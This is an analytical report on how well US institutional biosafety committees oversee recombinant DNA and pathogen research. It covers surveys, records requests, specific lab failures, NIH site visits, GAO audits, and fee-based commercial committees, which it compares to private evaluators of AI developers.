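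After more than 1,000 requests for records, Hammond found that removing room numbers and details of security systems was enough to satisfy security concerns, and that many records contained neither. Boston University posted all its minutes before any federal rule required it, although its scientists work on Ebola. Excessive redaction can also hide the safety problems that the records are meant to document. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory took nearly 17 months to answer one request. The minutes it sent suggested problems with equipment and with handling weapons agents, but were so heavily redacted that Hammond could not tell what the problems were.

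The concern about harassment is harder to dismiss. In 2004 the Medical College of Georgia left project details out of its minutes to keep researchers anonymous, and it later used numbers in place of names. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) rules this out because, according to NIH, names and agents are usually public already. That is true of most grants, but posting minutes puts a person's name, pathogen and campus together on one page that a search engine can find, which is a different exposure from an entry in a grants database. NIH has in effect decided that the public's interest in knowing who does the work outweighs this risk.

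Institutions make the first decision about what to redact. Howard University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* explains that the IBC and the compliance office redact whatever they deem sensitive or proprietary. NIH asks institutions to redact consistently and suggests written criteria, but readers cannot judge whether a given redaction was justified. A committee can also avoid redaction by putting little in its minutes. Minutes from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center typically recorded only that a meeting had occurred and who attended, and any substantive review was kept in annexes. Posting such minutes would satisfy the 2025 rule on timing but tell the public almost nothing. NIH proposes to narrow this gap in its 2026 draft policy by making a template for minutes compulsory.

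## What surveys of committees and biosafety staff have shown

Committee minutes rarely show whether members have had enough training, and they omit projects that never reached the committee. Researchers have surveyed committees and biosafety staff about such matters. The surveys cover many institutions at once, but they rely on the institutions' own accounts, which the researchers mostly could not verify.

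In May 1987 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all public- and private-sector biosafety committees. It found that members came from a wider range of scientific disciplines than when the committees first formed. Later surveys included more questions about how committees did their work.

### What committees admitted between 2002 and 2010

One group of researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many conducted expedited reviews without the full committee, both of which violated NIH's requirements. In the 2010 round, nearly 30 institutions reported having no formal process to ensure that experiments needing IBC review received it.

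The lack of a formal process is the most serious of these admissions. A committee at an institution without one sees only the projects that researchers choose to bring to it, so risky work could go on elsewhere on campus even if the committee's reviews were excellent and its minutes complete. The figure is credible as a minimum, because institutions had no obvious reason to invent this failing and some of the other institutions may have had a process on paper that nobody followed.

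The count of 30 can't be converted to a rate because Undark doesn't give the number of committees that answered in 2010. For training and expedited review, it gives only "many" instead of a count. The replies to Hammond's letters also showed that expedited review can range from a careful reading by two specialists to one person's signature.

Hammond's letters and NIH's two memos to institutions came in 2004, between the first and second survey rounds, so comparing the 2002 and 2007 answers might show whether public pressure changed what committees did. Undark reports the rounds together, so its figures can't show whether practice improved or got worse. Even with separate figures, a rise in the share of committees reporting training could come from a change in which committees replied.

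CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, a notice for a talk at Stanford University, mentions "serious ongoing problems" in survey data from hundreds of research institutions over four to five years. The notice doesn't identify the surveys, so it can't count as independent confirmation. The newest answers from the three survey rounds are sixteen years old and predate both the federal dual-use policy of 2014 and the rule on posting minutes.

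### How many people support a committee

IBC members have other jobs, and the committee depends on staff to handle applications, arrange meetings and keep records. Johnson and Dobos (2019), in *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, found that 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee dedicated to the IBC, compared with 86% for the committee that reviews animal research and 85% for the institutional review board.

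This gap doesn't prove that IBCs are short of staff, because a campus with a handful of genetic engineering projects may not need anyone full-time. In addition, 83% of institutions had a full-time employee for the wider biosafety programme, which covers laboratory inspections and training, and some IBCs without their own staff presumably borrow time from it. Johnson and Dobos also found that most biosafety officers report to a different administrative unit from the committee, so the person who inspects the laboratories often has a different boss from the people who approve the work.

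Most respondents to Johnson and Dobos's general survey of IBC and biosafety programmes said that their committee reviewed hazardous biological research beyond what the NIH Guidelines require. This is better evidence that the practice is common than Hammond's similar finding, which came only from institutions with high-containment laboratories. It also means that many committees with modest support have taken on work that NIH did not ask them to do.

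### The 2024 survey of biosafety professionals

In March and April 2024, Gillum, Tran and colleagues surveyed American biosafety staff about two federal policies on especially risky research (*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, 2024). The first, from 2014, concerns dual-use research of concern, or research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause widespread harm. It covers 15 listed agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, and relies on institutions to assess their own projects. The second, from 2017, guides federal funding for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, agents that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent and that could spread uncontrollably among people. Like the NIH Guidelines, both policies are conditions of federal funding.

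Gillum and colleagues sent the survey to 1,096 people, drawn from the members of ABSA International, the main professional association for biosafety staff, and from the IBC contacts registered with OSP. They received 541 full or partial responses (49%) and analysed the 520 from the United States. Respondents could skip questions, and more than half didn't state how long they had worked in the field.

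Respondents had limited confidence in the policies. They gave the dual-use policy an average of 2.80 for reducing risk and the pandemic pathogen policy 2.65, on a scale from 1 ("not effective at all") to 5 ("extremely effective"). Both averages are just below "moderately effective". Judging by the statistics in the paper, only about 250 people rated the dual-use policy and about 200 rated the pandemic pathogen policy. The averages did not differ significantly between universities, companies and government laboratories.

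The same respondents rated their own institutions more highly. When asked how well their workplace's system for reporting non-compliance, such as a hotline or an online form, picked up problems with this research, university staff gave it an average of 3.72, government staff 4.05 and commercial staff 3.35. Local reporting may well work better than federal policy, but people also tend to rate a system they help run generously. Respondents who trusted their own reporting system also rated the federal policies more highly, which Gillum and colleagues concede may reflect a general optimism about institutions.

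The answers varied more with the number of biosafety staff at the institution:

| Biosafety and biosecurity staff | Say the institution does dual-use research covered by the policy | Say it also reviews such research outside the policy | Average rating of the reporting system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 3.42 |
| 3 | 21% | 49% | 3.70 |
| 4 | 43% | 66% | 3.77 |
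| 5 or more | 56% | 56% | 3.99 |

Gillum and colleagues conclude that larger teams are better equipped for high-risk work, and they suggest that four is the optimal size. The data can't support such an exact figure. Institutions that do more dangerous research have more reason to hire biosafety staff, so the research may determine the size of the team. The third column is still informative, because a lone biosafety officer has little time to look for hazards that no rule requires them to consider. Sixty-eight respondents said they worked at an institution with one such person, and 19 said theirs had none.

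Universities and colleges also differed from for-profit organisations. At universities and colleges, 93 of 180 respondents said that their institution reviewed experiments for dual-use risk beyond the 2014 policy, compared with 12 of 44 at for-profit organisations. A project just outside the federal list would therefore get a dual-use review at some institutions but not at others.

Sixty-four survey respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said that their workplace did research that might produce enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Yet only three institutions had submitted such research to the Department of Health and Human Services for federal review under the 2017 policy. Gillum and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Respondents may define the category more broadly than the department does, most of the work may have no federal funding and so fall outside the policy, or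 the department may be missing most of it. The survey can't distinguish between them. If the third is correct, a system that depends on someone recognising and referring each case has failed dozens of times.

Respondents also reported little financial support for oversight. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), university staff rated this support 2.13 for dual-use research, 1.83 for pandemic pathogens, and 2.87 for select agents, which institutions must control by law. Gillum and colleagues call the two funding policies an unfunded mandate and suggest that staff may give them less attention as a result. Respondents rated their institution's dual-use training "somewhat good" and its pandemic pathogen training neither good nor bad. The policies require personnel to have training but don't specify what kind.

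### What biosafety staff asked NIH for

ABSA International (2026) surveyed biosafety professionals in 2025 and 2026, and in March 2026 it sent NIH its recommendations for a new biosafety policy along with pages of anonymous comments. It doesn't report how many people took part. Many comments show how many people "liked" them, and none has more than 12 likes. The comments therefore show what kinds of problems biosafety staff meet in their work, but not how common each one is.

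ABSA International asked NIH to set standards for the authority, support and funding of biosafety oversight comparable to those for the committees on human and animal research. One commenter wrote that many biosafety programmes were running on "skeletal budget/resources", with most of the liability and little authority. Another, who had moved from military research to a university, said that compliance there depended mainly on how much the institution chose to spend on it. These people have a professional interest in bigger biosafety budgets, but their account is consistent with the figures that Johnson and Dobos collected.

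ABSA International also wants NIH to publish full guidance on any new policy and offer continuing training before the policy takes effect. One commenter thought that understanding of the Guidelines had declined so much over the decades that people now treat risk groups and biosafety levels as interchangeable. That mistake would put some work with HIV or dengue virus at the wrong biosafety level.

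Members disagree about how strict qualifications should be. Some commenters wanted biosafety officers and committee members to have credentials, or at least hands-on laboratory experience. ABSA International opposes any requirement that biosafety officers hold advanced degrees or credentials, even though it runs a credentialing programme itself. It argues that people often can't obtain the credentials until mid-career, that the cost is too high for some, and that a small programme may not need them. Its position would keep small institutions from having to hire specialists they can't find, but it would leave each institution to decide who is competent.

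Many requests for clarity concerned gaps in the Guidelines themselves. Members asked NIH to say which duties it enforces and which it leaves to local judgement, to define how often "periodic" review should happen, and to gather the exemptions scattered through the main text and several appendices. One said the Guidelines' scope is so hard to determine that many committees review far more than they need to. Another asked for a way to assess new vector systems that the Guidelines don't name.

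A few commenters raised concerns about products whose behaviour is hard to predict, a problem that biological AI models would make worse. One asked NIH to prepare for AI-driven synthetic biology platforms, where people may have little insight into how a product works. Another wanted institutions to write a safety data sheet for every newly engineered "mystery agent" before bench work starts, because some institutions rely on the data for the parent protein.

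The main complaint about workload was that committees spend their time on the wrong projects. One member described researchers who put AAV vectors into mice and have to return to the full committee whenever they change the inserted gene. Another said their committee's chair estimated that a single member or the biosafety officer could handle about 75% of the work. ABSA International recommends review in three tiers, with the full committee reserved for the riskiest or least familiar work. In effect, it asks NIH to allow, for lower-risk projects, a form of the expedited review that many committees admitted to using in the earlier surveys.

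The strongest objection to removing low-risk work from the rules came from members who rely on those rules for their authority. One warned that researchers already show little respect for BSL-1 precautions unless staff can point to the NIH Guidelines, and that the change would take away this leverage. That comment drew 10 likes, nearly the most of any comment. Both sides may be right, since routine reviews use up hours that committees need for difficult cases but may also be the only reason some laboratories listen to the biosafety officer.

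### Different procedures and different decisions

People who work in the system often say that its standards are uneven. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long criticised US biosafety policy, told Undark that IBC oversight was "a very uneven system", though he said that the Rutgers committee, on which he had served for 20 years, worked well. A commenter in the ABSA surveys described "vastly different" procedures at different institutions for the same organism and manipulation. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes were rare in her experience, because institutions have too much to lose.

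The surveys can't settle this disagreement, partly because of who answers them. Half the people whom Gillum and colleagues approached did not reply, and staff at institutions with neglected programmes may have had the least time or the most reason to ignore the questions. The surveys also miss some of the worst cases, because a researcher who finds respondents through NIH's register or ABSA's membership won't reach an institution that has no committee and no biosafety staff, like the San Diego companies that Hammond identified. Surveys of laboratory practice share this weakness. *Biosafety Training and Incident-reporting Practices in the United States* (Chamberlain, Burnett and colleagues, 2009), for instance, surveyed biosafety professionals, so its respondents came mainly from places that employed one.

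Any support the surveys described here give to the claim of inconsistent standards rests on reported procedures, since none of them compared committees' decisions on the same protocol. Respondents reported whether they train members, how many staff they have, and whether they review work outside the rules. Two committees that differ on all of these could still assign the same experiment to the same biosafety level, and two with identical forms and training could assign it to different levels, since the Guidelines themselves describe risk assessment as subjective. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to send one protocol to many committees and compare the results.

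The published policies on AAV come closer, because under them Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City would start the same experiment at different levels. But these are general rules, and a committee may depart from its own after reading a particular application. The ABSA comments on AAV differ more than the policies do. One member wanted NIH to exempt low-risk AAV work in rodents from committee review, while another opposed any lighter review of AAV until someone had documented ten years of safety data. If both sit on committees, the same protocol could get very different reviewers, though each would still have to apply the current Guidelines and could be outvoted.

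A study could compare committees' decisions against the Guidelines' minimum containment levels. Researchers could count the committees that went below the minimum, which would normally be an error, separately from those that chose a stricter level. They could also check whether the committees put the experiment in the same section of the Guidelines, which was unclear from the posted minutes of the Los Angeles veterans' hospital. Committees would need to believe that the protocol was real, because members who knew they were being tested would probably read it more carefully than usual.

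## What individual failures and the federal response to them have shown

Institutions where a failure became public provide the best evidence of what goes wrong when a committee falls short, who notices, and what NIH does next. A questionnaire can show that a committee doesn't train its members, but it rarely covers the consequences.

### Virginia Tech's second review

Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined the IBC at Virginia Tech in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH decided that the committee was not working properly and made its members re-review all the relevant research on campus. Adelman, who later chaired the committee, told Undark that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping".

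As chair, Adelman worked through protocols of 50 to 100 pages and assigned them to members with the right expertise. If nobody on campus knew a pathogen, he sent the proposal to someone at another institution. He was seeking tenure at the time, which requires the approval of senior academics, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short. Some of those conversations became confrontational. NIH's conflict-of-interest rule covers members' financial interests and their own projects, but not this kind of pressure. Adelman was still convinced that committees can work well with a committed chair and strong university support.

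This is one person's recollection, about fifteen years later, and Undark doesn't report how NIH learned of the problem or whether the second review found anything dangerous. Still, it is good evidence that NIH can correct a committee's problems without affecting anyone's grants, once it knows something is wrong.

### Unreported infections at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually get from livestock, after cleaning a chamber used for aerosol experiments. The bacterium was a select agent, so federal law required the university to report the infection to the CDC, but it did not. Blood tests also indicated that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university did not report that either. Both incidents came out in 2007 through Hammond's requests for records.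 The CDC then suspended all the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

The duty to report lay with the university, so the biosafety committee was not mainly at fault. But the Guidelines also depend on institutions to report their own accidents, and this university failed to report for a year even though the law required it to. The law made more difference afterwards, because it allowed the CDC to halt the work within months.

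Even a cooperative institution can be slow to learn of an incident. In one of the incident reports that NIH (2022) released and the campaign group Judicial Watch put online, the Mayo Clinic's biosafety officer described an incident that took place on 10 February 2020. Her office learned of it more than six weeks later, through a self-report on 26 March. The clinic had paid for the project itself, so NIH would probably never have heard of the incident if the clinic had ignored the rule that the Guidelines also apply to privately funded work.

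### Boston University's hybrid virus

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a virus they had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The new virus killed 80% of the mice infected with it and the original strain killed 100%, but newspapers mostly reported the 80%. The university said its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the experiments. An official at the NIH institute that funds much of the laboratory's research said the institute had learned of them from the press and wanted to know why. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to disclose them.

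Few American committees work under closer scrutiny, since Boston, as Undark had reported, requires approval from an independent city committee for all research at BSL-3 or BSL-4. Nobody found that the committee had failed to meet or had ignored the Guidelines. The argument was about whether the government should pay for the experiment, which is the subject of the 2017 federal policy on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Biosafety committees don't make that decision. They decide whether a laboratory can contain an experiment.

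Earlier that year Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at the university, had told Undark that the city's rules did not necessarily make anyone safer. Leon Bethune of the city's health commission answered that its laboratory inspections provided assurance that federal oversight alone could not. The episode doesn't settle their disagreement. The city gave the work a second review but had no duty to tell the federal funder.

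Gillum and Vogel (2022), writing that same month, were more worried about the staff who do the checking. Biosafety jobs are often badly paid and have high turnover, and federal grants don't let researchers budget for biosafety staff, so institutions have to fund them from other sources. They warned that a shortage of resources could leave committees with too little or incorrect information. This is a general concern, and there is no sign that it explains what happened in Boston.

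### The government's own laboratories in 2014

Delegation does not explain all such failures. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) describes three at federal laboratories in 2014. The CDC contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a highly dangerous one, and in March it sent the mixture to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. Nobody there was harmed because the staff worked at BSL-3 rather than the usual BSL-2. In June, CDC scientists moved anthrax samples to a BSL-2 laboratory after trying to kill the bacteria with a method that nobody had validated for anthrax. In July, while a laboratory was moving out of NIH's main campus, someone found six vials of smallpox in a cold room there, in a cardboard box from 1954, and two of them still held live virus.

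Haines and Gronvall put the number of staff exposed to anthrax at 75. The Center for Public Integrity (2017) reported that the CDC took a week to realise its mistake and at first sent only two employees for testing. Officials then discovered that people had gone in and out of restricted areas without accurate records, and eventually monitored 81 people, none of whom fell ill.

The White House ordered a pause in laboratory work to check for other problems and turned to two expert committees, which made 33 recommendations in total. Haines and Gronvall found that by 2022, 6 of these had not been addressed and 11 had been only partly addressed. They relied on public sources, so they would have missed any changes that agencies did not make public. One missing item was an anonymous, no-blame system for reporting accidents, like the one pilots use to report near-misses. Such a system would be especially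 useful where regulators depend on people to report their own mistakes.

### NIH's site visits

NIH used to rely on paperwork to know that committees existed. At a December 2001 conference, Amy Patterson, then head of its Office of Biotechnology Activities, said about 450 had registered, 52% of them in universities and medical schools and 27% in industry. She said registration assured her office that a suitable mechanism of oversight was in place, according to NIH's summary of the conference, *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*. Less than three years later, Hammond was receiving letters from institutions whose registered committees had not met.

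The office did later go and look. In a set of answers for institutions, NIH explained that it would visit a representative sample of universities, companies, hospitals and government facilities, with help from a contractor, the Constella Group. The institution received a letter in advance and had to send:

- its roster and members' biographies
- two years of minutes, in the version it would give the public
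- a list of all registered projects, with the section of the Guidelines and the biosafety level for each
- any reports of accidents or violations from the previous five years

The visitors then interviewed the committee's chair and contact person, the biosafety officer, a senior administrator and several investigators. They held a debriefing before leaving, and NIH sent its findings to the institution in writing. If the visitors found a breach, NIH promised to work with the institution to correct it. NIH expected a single visit to be enough, and visits did not routinely include laboratory inspections.

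A visit like this would catch an idle committee, or a chair who approved projects alone, because there would be no proper minutes to send. A reviewer could also check the project list for any at the wrong biosafety level. But the list included only registered projects, so research that never reached the committee would stay hidden unless it came up in an interview. The visitors chose which investigators to interview in consultation with the committee's own contact person. The advance notice also gave a weak institution time to put its records in order. NIH had some reason to worry about that, since the biosafety officer in Hawaii had written Hammond's minutes from memory.

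Emory University's *Upcoming National Institutes of Health (NIH) Site Visit* (2014) announced that a team would visit on 18 March 2014 to evaluate the university's compliance, focusing mainly on its biosafety committee. This appears to be the latest visit on public record. NIH does not seem to have published the programme's overall results or announced when it ended.

NIH's visits to committees had certainly ended by 2022, when NIH's Jessica Tucker told Undark that auditing was not a funder's role. Although NIH had presented the visits mainly as a way to raise awareness and learn what institutions found difficult, they were effectively audits, because NIH checked committees without waiting for complaints. Tucker's argument is therefore better understood as describing a choice about how to use staff than a limit on what a funder can do. She said her office answered thousands of emails a year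 and stepped in when it found problems, and that paying for research responsibly includes overseeing it.

Critics think NIH is the wrong body to oversee research it funds. Ebright told Undark that lax oversight was the expected result of a programme that was "voluntary, not monitored, and not enforced", and he wants an independent federal agency with legal powers. In 1976, David Clem, a city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected that NIH would be both promoting and policing the research. David Gillum, a past president of ABSA International, said many in the profession would agree that NIH perhaps shouldn't police itself. NIH responds that an agency with detailed knowledge of the research is well placed to oversee it. That is a good reason to include NIH scientists on an inspection team, but it doesn't explain why no such team exists.

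### The self-assessment tool

NIH also published a checklist in 2009 for institutions to assess themselves, and revised it in March 2014, the month of the Emory visit. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014) has several dozen questions on membership, meetings, review, training and emergencies, each with NIH's comments and space for the institution's notes. Institutions "may use" the tool, which does not produce a score.

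Some of the questions address faults that the surveys and records requests had found. One is whether any individual or subgroup approves research for the whole committee, which breaks the Guidelines, according to the comment. Another is how the institution ensures that all research needing review reaches the committee. NIH suggests sharing information with the committees on animal and human research, working with the grants office and surveying departments. It labels this a "recommended practice", not a requirement, although the 2010 survey had shown that some institutions had no formal process for it.

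The 2014 edition also has some careless mistakes that leave two questions without relevant guidance. NIH printed a comment about how to hold meetings beside the question of how a committee handles members' conflicts of interest, and repeated it three questions later. It printed a comment about inviting investigators to attend meetings beside the question about written policies on redacting minutes.

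A conscientious biosafety officer could still use the checklist to persuade a dean. But it does little about the idle committees that worry critics most, because someone at the institution would have to decide to fill it in and then act on the answers.

### Has NIH ever withdrawn funds?

NIH has withdrawn funding over a breach of its Guidelines at least once, in a case that also involved other rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with bone marrow cells into which he had put recombinant DNA, without the approvals he needed. NIH found that he had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules on human participants, and he lost some of his grants. The case concerned one scientist's conduct towards patients, so it is weak evidence of what NIH would do to a university whose committee had stopped meeting.

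Undark wrote in 2022 that NIH could pull funding "at least in theory", but gave no example of it doing so. Virginia Tech had to repeat its reviews. The institutions that told Hammond they had no minutes received two general memos explaining the rules. NIH may have pulled funding in cases that never became public, but a university administrator deciding how much to spend on biosafety would have had little reason to fear losing the institution's grants.

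The federal government can cut off funding when it chooses to. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services suspended EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and proposed to bar it from federal funding over its supervision and reporting of the research under its grant. Whether a biosafety committee in Wuhan had done its job was a separate question, which NIH had shown little willingness to discuss. When Undark asked whether the Wuhan institute had ever registered a committee, NIH's spokesperson referred the magazine to a list of active committees that did not include the institute.

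In June 2025, following an executive order, NIH went further and suspended funding for a whole class of experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous. Neither action responded to a committee's failure. Both suggest that NIH can use its power over funding to enforce the Guidelines but is not in the habit of doing so.

### What government auditors have found

GAO has studied high-risk laboratories for many years, and committees under the Guidelines are only a small part of that subject. In 2014, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, it called oversight of these laboratories fragmented and self-policing. It also found that no federal body was responsible for planning how many of these laboratories there should be. GAO has long recommended assigning one body to assess the combined risk from all of them, including privately funded ones, but at the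 end of 2025 the job was still unassigned.

Two years after the anthrax accident, GAO examined the written policies of 8 departments and 15 agencies that deal with such laboratories. Its report, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), found that the policies of 5 departments and 9 agencies lacked at least one of six basic elements, such as training or inspections. CIDRAP's news report *GAO* lists the CDC, where the accident happened, among those whose policies had no section on reporting incidents. Without one, staff have to work out for themselves what to report, though its absence doesn't prove that they kept accidents quiet.

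GAO has also criticized the line between local and federal review. Agencies must refer research to the Department of Health and Human Services if they "reasonably anticipate" that it will create or involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in January 2023 GAO judged the phrase open to inconsistent interpretation, so the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. This unclear standard may help explain why, in the 2024 survey, staff at far more institutions reported such research than had sent any for federal review.

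GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reported that NIH had referred four projects as of July 2025. The researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. NIH officials said they supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year in the wider category of work on agents covered by the dual-use policy.

GAO was fairly satisfied with the written procedures. NIH's peer reviewers consider biohazards, and its staff use a checklist to look for safety problems. NIH will not fund a proposal that the local committee has rejected, so federal review relies partly on a local approval whose quality NIH doesn't routinely check. GAO did not examine this reliance on local approval, because it looked only at what happens before a grant is awarded or a government project starts. Its main complaint was that health agencies shared the results of their risk reviews, and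 the precautions that followed, with other parts of government but not with the public. The department neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendation to publish more, and said it would be open about such research once a new policy was in place.

By December 2025 the department and other agencies had carried out all but 9 of the 58 recommendations on biosafety and biosecurity that GAO had made over the previous decade. The unfinished ones include a clear standard for referring research and a body responsible for the whole system, both of which are harder to put in place than corrections to a manual.

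### Why known failures are a poor count

All these cases came to light because somebody looked or because something went visibly wrong. Hammond asked for records, the CDC noticed its own mistake with the anthrax, and the smallpox turned up because a laboratory happened to be moving out of the building. A committee that has approved routine mouse experiments with little scrutiny for twenty years may never cause an accident, so nobody will write about its poor reviews.

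The number of known failures therefore depends as much on how well committees are checked as on how many fail. If 100 committees failed in a country where outsiders discover one failure in twenty, the public would hear of five. If 20 failed in a country where inspectors find half, the public would hear of ten and might conclude that the second country's committees were worse. If NIH stops its site visits, fewer failures will probably become public, but that would not be evidence that committees had improved.

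Poor definitions can also lower the count. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a separate report with the same main title as the one on written policies, examined cases in which some pathogens survive an attempt to kill them, as happened with the anthrax. It recommended that the CDC and NIH agree on what counts as inactivation, so that the government could find out how often it fails. GAO also said, in remarks quoted by HSToday, that unless inspection results are routinely reported, senior officials cannot tell whether lapses that look isolated come from a wider weakness.

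Publicity can also make the system look worse than it is to readers who know it only through its scandals, because reporters don't write about the committee that noticed a missing precaution and sent the form back. The known cases show that a registered committee isn't necessarily a working one and how a committee can fail, but we can't infer from them how many committees do fail.

NIH may be able to make a better estimate. It set out to visit a representative sample of institutions, and it sent its written findings to each one it visited. If those letters survive, someone could request them and count how many of the committees were doing their job.

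## Committees and review boards that work for a fee

The universities and federal laboratories in these cases reviewed their own work. Many clinics instead use a commercial IBC, a biosafety committee that a company sets up and runs for them. This is the closest existing match to a private evaluator working for an AI developer. In both, an outside company applies government rules, the organisation under review or its business partner chooses the company, and the company hopes for repeat business.

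### How a company runs a clinic's committee

Most of the demand comes from clinical trials. Gene therapies and mRNA vaccines contain recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, so a clinic that gives them to volunteers often needs an IBC even if it has never done genetic engineering. Sabai, one of the companies, sets up the committee, registers it with NIH, administers it and coordinates its review with the IRB's. It also offers a second committee for gene transfer trials to institutions that already have one. Albany Medical College has two entries in NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committees with current registrations*, one under its own name alone and one also marked "WCG Clinical", the name of another of the companies.

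The company finds most of the members. Undark reported in 2022 that Advarra, a large competitor, contracts a core group of experts who sit on hundreds of committees. Advarra also keeps a network of community members in every major US city whom it can call on at short notice to fill the outside seats. WCG (2022) tells institutions that each committee it runs includes at least one of their own employees.

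Prices are low. Chris Jenkins, who founded Clinical Biosafety Services in 2017, told Undark that companies paid around $6,000 a year for its service and that the members it recruited earned about $150 a meeting. He had 37 full-time employees for more than 500 committees, or one for every 13 or 14. WCG says its services for commercially sponsored trials usually cost the institution running the trial nothing, so the drug company presumably pays for the review of its own product.

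Fast review is a large part of what the companies sell. Advarra told Undark that it aimed to review proposals within six business days, and its *IBC services* now promises "10 days or less from submission to review". If those are calendar days, the target has changed little. Advarra's *Why Institutions Should Consider an Externally Administered IBC* suggests that an institution with an outside committee can present itself as "gene therapy ready" and attract more trial sponsors.

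By Undark's count, three companies together ran more than 1,000 committees in 2022. Advarra alone now claims more than 1,500 research sites. WCG (2023) says it has registered over 1,000 committees since 2000, but that is a running total and may include closed committees. The companies' figures are marketing, but the growth is real, since NIH's register held only about 450 committees of all kinds in December 2001.

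WCG and Advarra also dominate private review of research on human participants, and both grew by buying competitors. WCG began as a merger of two private IRBs in 2012 and had bought four more by the time GAO published *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Advarra began as a merger in 2017 and then bought three more. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, owned both in January 2023 and had indicated they might sell shares to the public.

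One company reviewing for many sites should make decisions more consistent, which biosafety staff have long wanted. CenterWatch's *WIRB-Copernicus Group (WCG) celebrates IBC review milestone* reported that over 16 years WCG had held 4,000 committee meetings on more than 310 gene transfer trials and 27 laboratory projects. That is about a dozen meetings per project, probably in large part because each site in a trial has its own committee. When the same experts sit on those committees, volunteers at different sites should get similar protection. But if the experts misjudge a vector, they will probably repeat the mistake at every site, whereas separate university committees might disagree and expose it.

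Some sites have committees from several companies. NIH lists Alliance for Multispecialty Research's clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, under Clinical Biosafety Services, WCG and Advarra. NIH doesn't explain why, but sponsors may prefer different companies. WCG also lets institutions choose which projects to submit to it. Each committee may therefore see only part of a site's work, and a sponsor who dislikes one company's decisions could switch to another that already has a committee there. Nobody appears to have documented a sponsor switching for that reason.

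NIH's draft biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), would require an institution to state in its biosafety assurance whether it uses an externally administered committee. The institution would remain responsible for compliance either way. The draft would also bar committee members from reviewing a project if they have a direct financial "or any other conflict of interest". Read strictly, this might cover someone who earns much of their income from a company that depends on the sponsor's business, although NIH may not intend that.

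### The argument about fees and leniency

Critics of fee-based review told Undark that a company known for rejecting projects could lose clients. David Gillum, the former ABSA president, worried about whether these committees "truly represent the institution and the community". Companies had asked him to serve as a community member even though he is a biosafety expert. He still thought the committees met NIH's requirements.

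Daniel Eisenman, who runs Advarra's biosafety services, replied that "compensation is not affected based on the committee decision". He added that rubber-stamping would damage Advarra's reputation and with it the value of its reviews.

The point about pay fairly answers the suspicion that members earn more by approving, but it doesn't cover the company, which chooses the members and depends on repeat business from sponsors. Reputation could restrain the company, because sponsors have good reason to want a sound review when an accident at one clinic could delay the whole trial. However, when nothing goes wrong, sponsors can rarely tell a careful approval from a careless one, and the careless one is quicker. Reputation therefore protects the public only if somebody checks the reviews and publishes the results.

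Private IRBs face the same charge, and GAO asked six of them how they deal with it. Five barred people involved in business operations from sitting on the board. Some also barred members from owning shares in the company, or kept investors from seeing which studies the board was reviewing. Boards inside universities, hospitals and other institutions had similar rules, and four of the five that GAO asked barred people who bring in the institution's research funding. But some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

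Three experts GAO interviewed thought that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to please a client. Other interviewees said private investment had brought better-trained staff and more resources. Four private boards took about a week to begin reviewing a study, while three boards inside institutions took three to eight weeks. Leniency is one possible reason for the difference, but private boards also pay their members and meet more often, and some university boards spend time improving a study's design as well as checking that it is safe.

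### GAO's undercover test

GAO had already tested private IRBs covertly between January 2008 and March 2009, as Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. His investigators invented a medical device company, with a mailbox for an address, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device had made-up specifications and matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators also forged a CV and a medical licence for a fictitious researcher.

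The investigators then searched online for private IRBs and picked three that seemed to require less initial paperwork than others. They sent each the same protocol, which included deliberately vague passages, and communicated with them only by email or fax.

One board approved the protocol seven to none, after asking for and receiving a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The board wrote in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason to skip a risk assessment, although a quick search of the FDA's database would have found no such clearance. Nobody on the board asked for the results of the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

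The other two boards asked for so much information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the animal results, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would mark his incisions. Staff at one board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other called it the riskiest he had seen there.

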